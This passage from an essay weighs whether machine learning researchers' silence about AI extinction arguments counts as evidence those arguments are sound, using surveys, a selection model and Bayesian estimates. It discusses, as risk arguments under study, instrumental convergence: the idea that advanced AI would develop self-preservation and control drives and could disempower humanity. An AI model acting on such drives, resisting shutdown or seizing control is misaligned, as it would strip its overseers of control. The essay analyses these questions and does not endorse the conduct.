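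Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. Although most participants didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is very close to the idea the term describes. Some of them may have met the argument under another name, while some people who knew the term may never have studied the argument. It also isn't unusual to not know a specialised term, since 41 per cent were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks.

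These figures most weaken the claim that silent researchers must have private reasons for rejecting the argument. Suppose the survey is representative and familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" is a fair guide to familiarity with the argument. Then even if every researcher who knew a little about it had a good private reason to reject it, those researchers would make up only 37 in every 100. The other 63 would be silent because they knew too little about the argument to answer it.

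The figures are weaker evidence against the claim that the arguments must be sound because nobody has refuted them. That claim requires only that enough people who could find a flaw know the arguments, even if the typical researcher does not. If 21 per cent of 10,000 machine learning researchers know instrumental convergence fairly well, that is 2,100 people. The strength of the claim then depends on how closely they have examined the argument and whether they are the sort of people who would have found any flaw in it.

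### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Field found that people less familiar with AI safety terms tended to be less worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it well or fairly well.

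The correlations are weak, although Field calls this link strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity with the alignment problem correlated at only about −0.1 with the same opinion and similar ones. With roughly 100 participants, correlations weaker than about 0.2 can easily arise by chance.

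The safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics, and they knew the safety terms much better. A few people at the extreme on both questions can produce a correlation of this size even if there is none among everyone else.

People who think AI is dangerous may also know more about it because they have more reason to read about it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) found a stronger correlation, 0.47, between knowing little about AI and thinking it less important, and suggested this explanation. But participants in the same experiment who read essays about AI risk became more concerned, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

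Field tried something similar by giving each participant one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern about AI rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment would probably have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short extract is also a poor substitute for studying the whole case.

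The low response rate is the survey's main weakness. People who already find AI safety interesting are more likely to answer a survey about it, so unfamiliarity may be more common among researchers in general. Even without this problem, the 63 per cent figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, because the sample was 111 people. The survey also predates Yudkowsky and Soares's book and Coxon's resignation, which brought the arguments to many more people.

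There seems to be no newer survey of how well machine learning researchers know the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event how much they had already heard or read about the arguments, but they had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The survey that Sandle reports covered what researchers wanted to happen, so it doesn't show what they had read.

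### Why the people who know the arguments tend to agree with them

Even if we could find the researchers who know the arguments best, their agreement might not mean much. The economist Philip Trammell explains why with a simple model, which Noosphere89 (2025) quotes in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How convincing the arguments seem depends partly on how strong they are and partly on chance. People who aren't convinced lose interest and leave. Those who are fairly convinced raise their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and again decide whether to continue.

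Suppose there are five rounds, and each convinces 70 per cent of the people who hear it. If 1,000 people start, this is what happens:

| Round | Hear it | Are convinced | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Only 168 people, about 17 per cent, accept the whole case. But they are 70 per cent of the 240 who heard all of it, so believers can truthfully say that most people who have studied the arguments agree with them. They can also say that most sceptics never heard the whole case, since 760 of the 832 left before the fifth round. Whichever round a sceptic rejected, most people who heard it found it convincing.

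None of this depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose each round would convince 80 per cent of listeners if the case were sound and 70 per cent if it weren't. Learning that a randomly chosen person who heard the last round was convinced by it multiplies the odds that the case is sound by only 1.14. Learning that a randomly chosen person who heard the first round went on to accept the whole case nearly doubles the odds, because that would happen to 33 per cent of people if the case were sound and 17 per cent if it weren't. A good survey would therefore choose researchers at random and pay all of them, including those who would otherwise have stopped early, to study the entire case.

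In this model, a flaw in a late step could also go unnoticed. If the mistake is in round five, 760 of the 1,000 people never have a chance to find it, and the 240 who do have already accepted four rounds. If people who are good at spotting mistakes tend to leave early, the late steps may lose their best critics. In a comment, Noosphere89 quotes the writer 1a3orn, who compares this to email scams that begin with an obviously implausible story, which drives away sceptical people and leaves only the most trusting. Similarly, a weak opening argument could protect later ones from criticism, even if nobody intended it to.

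Field's results fit this model, which predicts that people who know more about AI risk arguments will be more worried even if the arguments are bad. But the results also fit the view that good arguments persuade people who take the time to learn them, and we can't tell from the survey which is right. The model also leaves out researchers who stop because they are busy and those who never hear the first round. In Field's survey, a third of participants had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, so many researchers may be silent without having rejected the arguments.

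Sceptics can have the same problem. Someone who finds the first reply to an AI risk argument convincing may read more replies, while someone who finds it weak may stop. People who have read every reply will then tend to think the replies are good.

### Critics who engaged badly

Raemon, a member of the LessWrong forum, where people have debated AI risk for years, objects in a comment that critics did engage with the arguments, but badly. For a long time Raemon wasn't fully persuaded by the arguments, because a clever writer can make a false conclusion sound convincing. Over about four years, Raemon read replies by critics, including Hanson, and took the critics less seriously because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon has since found some who dealt with most of the real points, but still doesn't think their counterarguments show that AI is safe.

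Bad replies to an argument support it only if a flaw in the argument would probably have drawn better ones. Trammell's model suggests that it might not, because many critics leave before they hear the later steps. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* attributes a similar explanation to Hanson: small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own vocabulary, which outsiders seldom bother to learn, so outsiders' objections are about whether the belief is plausible in general. Noosphere89 agrees with Raemon that bad replies are some evidence for the arguments, but thinks this kind of selection limits how much anyone can learn from the replies.

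Some critics may also be right that an argument is wrong without being able to say why, as with the argument about baldness. Garfinkel gives the example of Zeno's argument that motion is impossible, and says nobody could clearly describe its mistake until about 1900, when mathematicians had the right concepts. AI risk arguments also use concepts that are hard to define, such as intelligence and goals. A mistake in them could be even harder to notice, because their conclusion, unlike Zeno's, isn't obviously false. Garfinkel therefore gives some weight to people's sense that something is wrong, even when the objection they offer is poor.

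Informed readers don't always agree about which replies are bad. Raemon names Hanson as a critic who missed the point, while Garfinkel counts him among the few who wrote a substantial critique. Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would improve through more computing power and many small advances rather than one great insight. In 2020 Garfinkel thought this had held up well. People on both sides can at least check the prediction against what has happened since.

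## Whether a researcher who saw a flaw would say so

About one in five participants in Field's survey knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Suppose one of them found a serious mistake in the argument that relies on it. The lack of rebuttals from machine learning academics is good evidence that the argument is sound if such a researcher would almost certainly publish a rebuttal, but very weak evidence if they would probably only tell a colleague.

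### Where a rebuttal would appear

Machine learning researchers publish mostly in short conference papers. In a typical one, they describe a method, compare it with older methods and report which did better. They have no more reason to mention human extinction there than Pliny had to name Pompeii in a letter about his uncle's death. Someone who searched ten thousand of these papers and found no rebuttal of an AI risk argument would have learned almost nothing about whether researchers saw a flaw in it, because researchers don't write these papers to list the arguments they disbelieve.

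A rebuttal fits more naturally in a philosophy journal, an essay, a blog or an interview, and critics have published most of their replies to AI risk arguments in places like these. Since 2024, ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, has also accepted position papers, which argue for an opinion instead of reporting an experiment. A researcher with a good rebuttal now has a respectable place to publish it within the field, so silence since 2024 is slightly stronger evidence than earlier silence.

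It also matters who has a reason to write a rebuttal. The historian Garraghan thought we could be certain that a writer would mention something only if staying silent would harm the writer's own interests. By that test, we should look first at employees of AI companies, many of whom own shares in them. An employee who could show that the company's product won't kill everyone would greatly help the company. The founders of the AI company Mechanize published a long rebuttal. Philosophers also have a motive, since finding flaws in arguments is part of their job.

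A machine learning professor who saw a flaw in an AI risk argument would have little reason to write a rebuttal. A careful one takes weeks and does little for a career that depends on new methods and results. Even if a hundred professors had noticed the same flaw, it would not be very surprising if none of them had written it up.

### What researchers answer when someone asks

Researchers who would never write an essay about AI risk may still spend fifteen minutes on a questionnaire. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed one to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted these answers into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The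 table gives some of the results.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention given to long-term risks in AI safety. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, draws a stronger conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

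Nearly 97 per cent of the answers did not mention existential risk, and the title suggests that the people who wrote them are not concerned about it. This is an argument from silence. But the question was about only one worry. A father who says he worries most about his daughter's speeding may also worry about her driving drunk. We would have to ask him about drunk driving before inferring that he doesn't.

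In the same survey, the team also asked directly about some of the other worries, which provides a good check on the open question. A large majority agreed that they worried about AI harming some people more than others, yet only 3.8 per cent of the answers to the open question were about inequality. Cybercrime was one of the three harms researchers most often chose from a list, but only 1.2 per cent of the open answers were about security and 0.9 per cent about fraud, though some answers in the "malicious use" category were probably about crime too. The open question therefore missed most of the people who had at least one of these worries, and it could easily have missed most of those who worry about extinction.

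Researchers give a very different impression when asked for a probability. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

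These results don't contradict the 3 per cent figure. Misinformation from AI is already common, so a researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still name misinformation first. If researchers in the two surveys held the same views, between one in 11 and one in 15 of those who gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance would name existential risk as their greatest worry. The share would be higher if we included the answers about alignment and control, which Karanam mentions as a reason the 3 per cent figure is incomplete.

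Still, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies ought to be almost anybody's greatest worry. If a researcher gives that figure when asked but otherwise thinks mostly about misinformation, the figure may be a guess that has little to do with the researcher's other beliefs. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most people who answer these surveys carry out a careful risk analysis.

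The answers give some support to Dietterich's view. Grace's team randomly assigned people different versions of the question. The median was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10 per cent when the cause had to be human inability to control AI, even though the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. The *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the organisation that runs these surveys, also mentions an experiment in which other researchers first told people about rare events such as death by lightning. These people then gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than others had. Grace replies that this is a single, very surprising result, and that even rough guesses disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

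That reply seems right, since it depends only on the answers being sincere. But we can't learn much from the surveys about whether researchers have found a flaw in the arguments. In 2023 only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent, so many people evidently gave this answer without having studied any argument.

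The people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. If studying the arguments usually revealed an obvious flaw, we might expect them to give lower ones. This is evidence that there is no well-known private refutation, but it is weak because, as in Trammell's model, people who find the first arguments unconvincing may stop thinking about the subject.

Neither survey collected rebuttals. Someone who answers "0 per cent" expresses disbelief without explaining what is wrong with any argument. One of O'Donovan's respondents wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, only about how people use much stupider systems. That researcher may have had a good reason but didn't give one. More people named hype as their greatest worry than named existential risk, so a search for published rebuttals would have missed plenty of scepticism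 in the field.

Both sets of answers are also old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but had not published the results when Grace wrote the *FAQ*. Sandle reports a more recent survey in which over half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI, which suggests that opinions may have changed a good deal since 2024. But a researcher can want to slow down without giving a high probability of extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable.

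### An unanswered invitation

Grace's team invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2023 survey, and about 17,000 did not. One of them was Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. In the same article she criticised the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, so her missing answer was not a sign that she had nothing to say.

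Dietterich read the questions and did not take part either. He objected that many of them were written from the point of view of people who expect a catastrophe. For some, respondents had to suppose that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

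Mitchell and Dietterich look the same in the survey data. One was busy and the other disagreed with the questions, which we know only because a journalist asked them why.

A commenter on AI Impacts' post of the results suggested a third explanation, that many researchers ignored the survey because AI risk doesn't concern them. This could bias the results even though we could infer very little from any one person's failure to answer. Suppose half of all researchers are concerned about AI risk, and 20 per cent of them answer the survey, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Someone who doesn't answer is then 52 per cent likely to be unconcerned, up from 50. But 63 per cent of those who answer are concerned, so the survey would make the field look considerably more concerned than it is.

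To limit this, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the subject in its invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. People who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer, which also suggests that AI risk enthusiasts did not produce it. In 2024 Grace's team asked people who had declined to take part why they did so. Only twelve explained, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they objected to the effects they expected such research to have.

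The response rate to O'Donovan's survey was lower. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3 per cent of those it had emailed. We can't tell from the silence of the other 95,000 or so whether many of them were deeply worried about extinction or many thought the whole subject absurd.

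### Why researchers keep quiet

The machine learning researcher David Krueger knew the arguments for AI risk before 2012. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), he recalled assuming that other researchers must have good reasons not to worry. Karnofsky had made the same guess from outside the field. After ten years in the field, Krueger had come to think the reasons were mainly cultural and historical.

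In Krueger's account, AI had disappointed people so many times by 2012 that most researchers no longer asked what would happen if they created human-level intelligence. They worked on specific tasks, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the old worry that AI might kill everyone, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and the worry as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. No safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone, which Krueger thinks makes the worry easy to dismiss.

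Krueger is a good witness to what colleagues said and did, but is less reliable about their motives, because people who accept an argument tend to think that those who reject it have bad reasons. Krueger's account also explains why researchers are silent better than it explains why they might be wrong. Researchers in a field that rewards experiments have little reason to write about extinction, whether they want to defend the idea or refute it.

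Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, put more weight on embarrassment. He argued in 2022 that researchers avoided talking about artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most tasks) because it sounded strange and they didn't want to seem like outsiders. He said they also feared that colleagues would take talk of danger as an attack on the field. As a result, he argued, when one researcher became more worried, the others usually didn't hear about it.

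Some people think researchers keep quiet to protect their salaries. Bensinger considered this only a small part of the explanation, because researchers could have said much more without coming close to losing their jobs, and many could easily have found others.

Embarrassment better explains why researchers did not warn people than why they did not write rebuttals. Someone who explains why AI will not kill everyone sounds sensible, at least to colleagues who already think so. But a serious rebuttal still takes weeks of work on a subject those colleagues find silly, and Bensinger thought the safest way to look respectable was to avoid it altogether.

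Bensinger also suspected that many researchers stayed quiet because they had no simple, powerful reply. He pointed out that people enjoy mocking a view they think is crazy if they can show their friends at a glance what is wrong with it. This is a good reason to think that AI risk arguments contain no mistake that someone could explain in two sentences on social media. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a mistake that would take thirty pages to explain, since hardly anyone would write thirty pages for fun.

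The forecaster Nuño Sempere has a different explanation for the shortage of rebuttals. Sempere wrote in 2023 that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time finding arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had spent as much effort on arguments that it isn't. MIRI could pay Bensinger to communicate its views, but there was no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to pay someone to say MIRI was wrong. Sempere still put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 per cent. A fellow forecaster added that sceptics might have a much better case if someone could make them work on it for years.

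Bensinger replied that people in machine learning far outnumber the AI safety community and have financial and social reasons to argue that their work is safe. He also pointed out that MIRI's founders originally wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and changed their minds when they looked into it more carefully. A large number of arguments on one side doesn't show bias, because we would also expect that if the side were right.

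Bensinger is right that the field could produce excellent rebuttals if it tried, and that MIRI's history counts against the idea that it was set up to frighten people. But he says in the same reply that academics have a strong incentive to ignore the subject, because papers about it are hard to publish at the best venues. If so, the size of the field doesn't make rebuttals much more likely. A thousand researchers who each slightly prefer to think AI is safe may produce fewer rebuttals than one person whose job is to write them. Sempere's complaint is weaker now than in 2023, since several philosophers and the founders of Mechanize have published detailed replies, but far more people still work full time on AI risk than on criticising arguments for it.

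### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X that drew over 110 million views. According to Common Dreams, he also wrote that many of his colleagues privately feared that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, chose to answer the post. He said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. He considered the risk from existing models low but worried about what companies would build next.

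Other researchers then gave their own views. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Klainerman collects higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

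Axios points out that prominent people in AI had been publicly saying similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

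John Schulman, one of the signatories, said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters if researchers stay silent because they think their colleagues would find their fears strange. Each researcher sees that the others are silent, takes this as confirmation, and says nothing. Once a few people speak, the others learn that they misjudged their colleagues, and many may speak within a few days.

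The order of events in September fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Journalists were also phoning AI researchers that week to ask about extinction, which gave people who had always been willing to talk a chance to do so. We have only Coxon's word that *many* colleagues privately held such extreme fears, and a handful of public endorsements can't show how common those fears were.

Speaking out may have cost some people money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic when the company was expected to go public within weeks. But he gave it up because he left, and Hubinger said much the same thing while keeping his job. Some people thought Hubinger's post was a terrible blunder, and others thought it was a clever advertisement for how powerful Anthropic's products were. If frightening people does help to sell AI, employees of AI companies have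 less reason to publish a rebuttal than Garraghan's test would suggest.

The people who endorsed Coxon's warning were expressing fears, and several of them are AI safety researchers, so their statements are poor evidence about whether researchers in other areas privately know of a flaw. Soon afterwards, in October, Klainerman published an essay rebutting the predictions of extinction. But he is a mathematician, and he had already criticised the same claims in January and August, so he had not been keeping quiet.

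### An estimate for 5,000 researchers

McGrew's method can show how these considerations combine. The figures here are illustrative, and only the first has any survey behind it. Suppose that an AI risk argument contains a real flaw, and that for any one machine learning researcher:

- the probability that they know the argument is 0.2, in line with Field's figure for instrumental convergence;
- the probability that they see the flaw, if they know the argument, is 0.5;
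- the probability that they write it up, if they see it, is 0.02;
- the probability that we find what they wrote is 0.5.

Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.001 that this researcher would give us a rebuttal if the argument had a flaw, which leaves a 99.9 per cent chance of silence. If we assume that silence is certain when the argument has no flaw, the likelihood ratio of the silence is 1.001. That would raise the probability that the argument has no flaw from 50 to 50.03 per cent, so a particular researcher's silence is negligible evidence.

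If there are 5,000 researchers and they are independent, the probability that all of them are silent about a real flaw is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 149, which raises the probability that there is no flaw from 50 to over 99 per cent. Someone who accepts these figures and the assumption of independence should therefore treat the silence as very strong evidence that the argument is sound.

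But independence is not a reasonable assumption here. O'Donovan's team found over 165,000 people who had posted AI papers online in about four years. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of rebutting a flawed argument, we should expect about 165 rebuttals. If we found none, we would have to be more certain that the argument was sound than anyone should be about a prediction involving machines that don't exist yet. It is much more likely that the researchers share a reason for keeping quiet, such as the embarrassment that Bensinger describes or the lack of any reward for writing rebuttals.

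If there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared cause like this would silence everyone, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, however many researchers we count. For 5,000 researchers it is 1.99, which raises the probability that there is no flaw from 50 to 67 per cent. The table shows how that probability changes with the other figures.

| Change | One researcher's chance of giving us a rebuttal | No flaw, if the 5,000 are independent | No flaw, with a 50% chance of a shared cause |
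|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.001 | 99% | 67% |
| Five times as likely to write it up | 0.005 | almost 100% | 67% |
| A tenth as likely to write it up | 0.0001 | 62% | 55% |
| Each of the four probabilities is half as large | 0.00006 | 58% | 54% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because evidence that looked overwhelming almost disappears if all four guesses are twice as high as they should be. An error that large is easy to make, since few people could say with confidence whether half of the researchers who know an argument would see its flaw, or only a quarter. With a shared cause, the result changes less, but only because the evidence was never very strong.

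The difficulty of the flaw can also be a shared cause of silence, even if everyone is free to speak. In the original figures, half of the people who know the argument would see the flaw. Suppose it is equally likely that the flaw is subtle and only one in a thousand of them would see it. If it is subtle, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 5,000 gives us a rebuttal. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 149 to 2, just as it does if there is a one-half chance of a taboo. The weakness in Bensinger's point about mockery is therefore that it can rule out obvious flaws but leave subtle ones about as likely as before.

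### What published rebuttals change

People have published rebuttals, so the calculation must also account for them. Suppose a philosopher publishes a reply that seems fairly convincing. Suppose also that the chance of somebody publishing a reply this good was 90 per cent if the argument has a flaw and 30 per cent if it doesn't, because clever people can write convincing criticisms of sound arguments. Finding the reply then triples the odds of a flaw, which reduces the probability that the argument is sound from 50 to 25 per cent.

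We can combine this reply with the silence of the 5,000 researchers, assuming the two are independent evidence. If there is a one-half chance that the silence has a shared cause, it multiplies the odds in favour of the argument by 1.99, and the reply divides them by 3. The probability that the argument is sound is then 40 per cent, so one fairly good reply outweighs the silence of the 5,000. If the researchers were independent of one another, the probability would be 98 per cent, and the reply would hardly matter.

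How strongly a reply counts against the argument depends heavily on its quality. If it only asks why a superintelligent machine would do something stupid, people would probably have written it whether or not the argument had a flaw. If the chance of seeing such a reply is 90 per cent when the argument is flawed and 80 per cent when it is sound, instead of 90 and 30, the reply reduces the probability that the argument is sound only from 50 to 47 per cent. Ten such replies do not provide ten times as much evidence, because critics read one another and repeat the same objections.

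A published reply also gives other researchers less reason to write their own. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that the step from "power is useful" to "AI systems would disempower humanity" is unsupported can send people Thorstad's paper. So we can't assume that everyone who has stayed silent since that paper appeared failed to find the flaw.

### Silence as a sign of safety

The same calculation applies to the argument that AI must be safe because the people building it aren't warning us. That argument depends on whether researchers who saw a danger would speak about it. Embarrassment is an even better reason for silence here, because a person who predicts human extinction sounds stranger than one who denies it. If there was a one-half chance that embarrassment would have kept everyone quiet about a real danger, even complete silence could at most have doubled the odds that AI was safe.

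Many researchers have warned about AI. Their warnings are some evidence of danger, but people also warn about disasters that never come. Suppose warnings like these had a 95 per cent chance of appearing if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who started with the 5 per cent median from Grace's survey, and had not already taken the warnings into account, should raise it to about 9 per cent.
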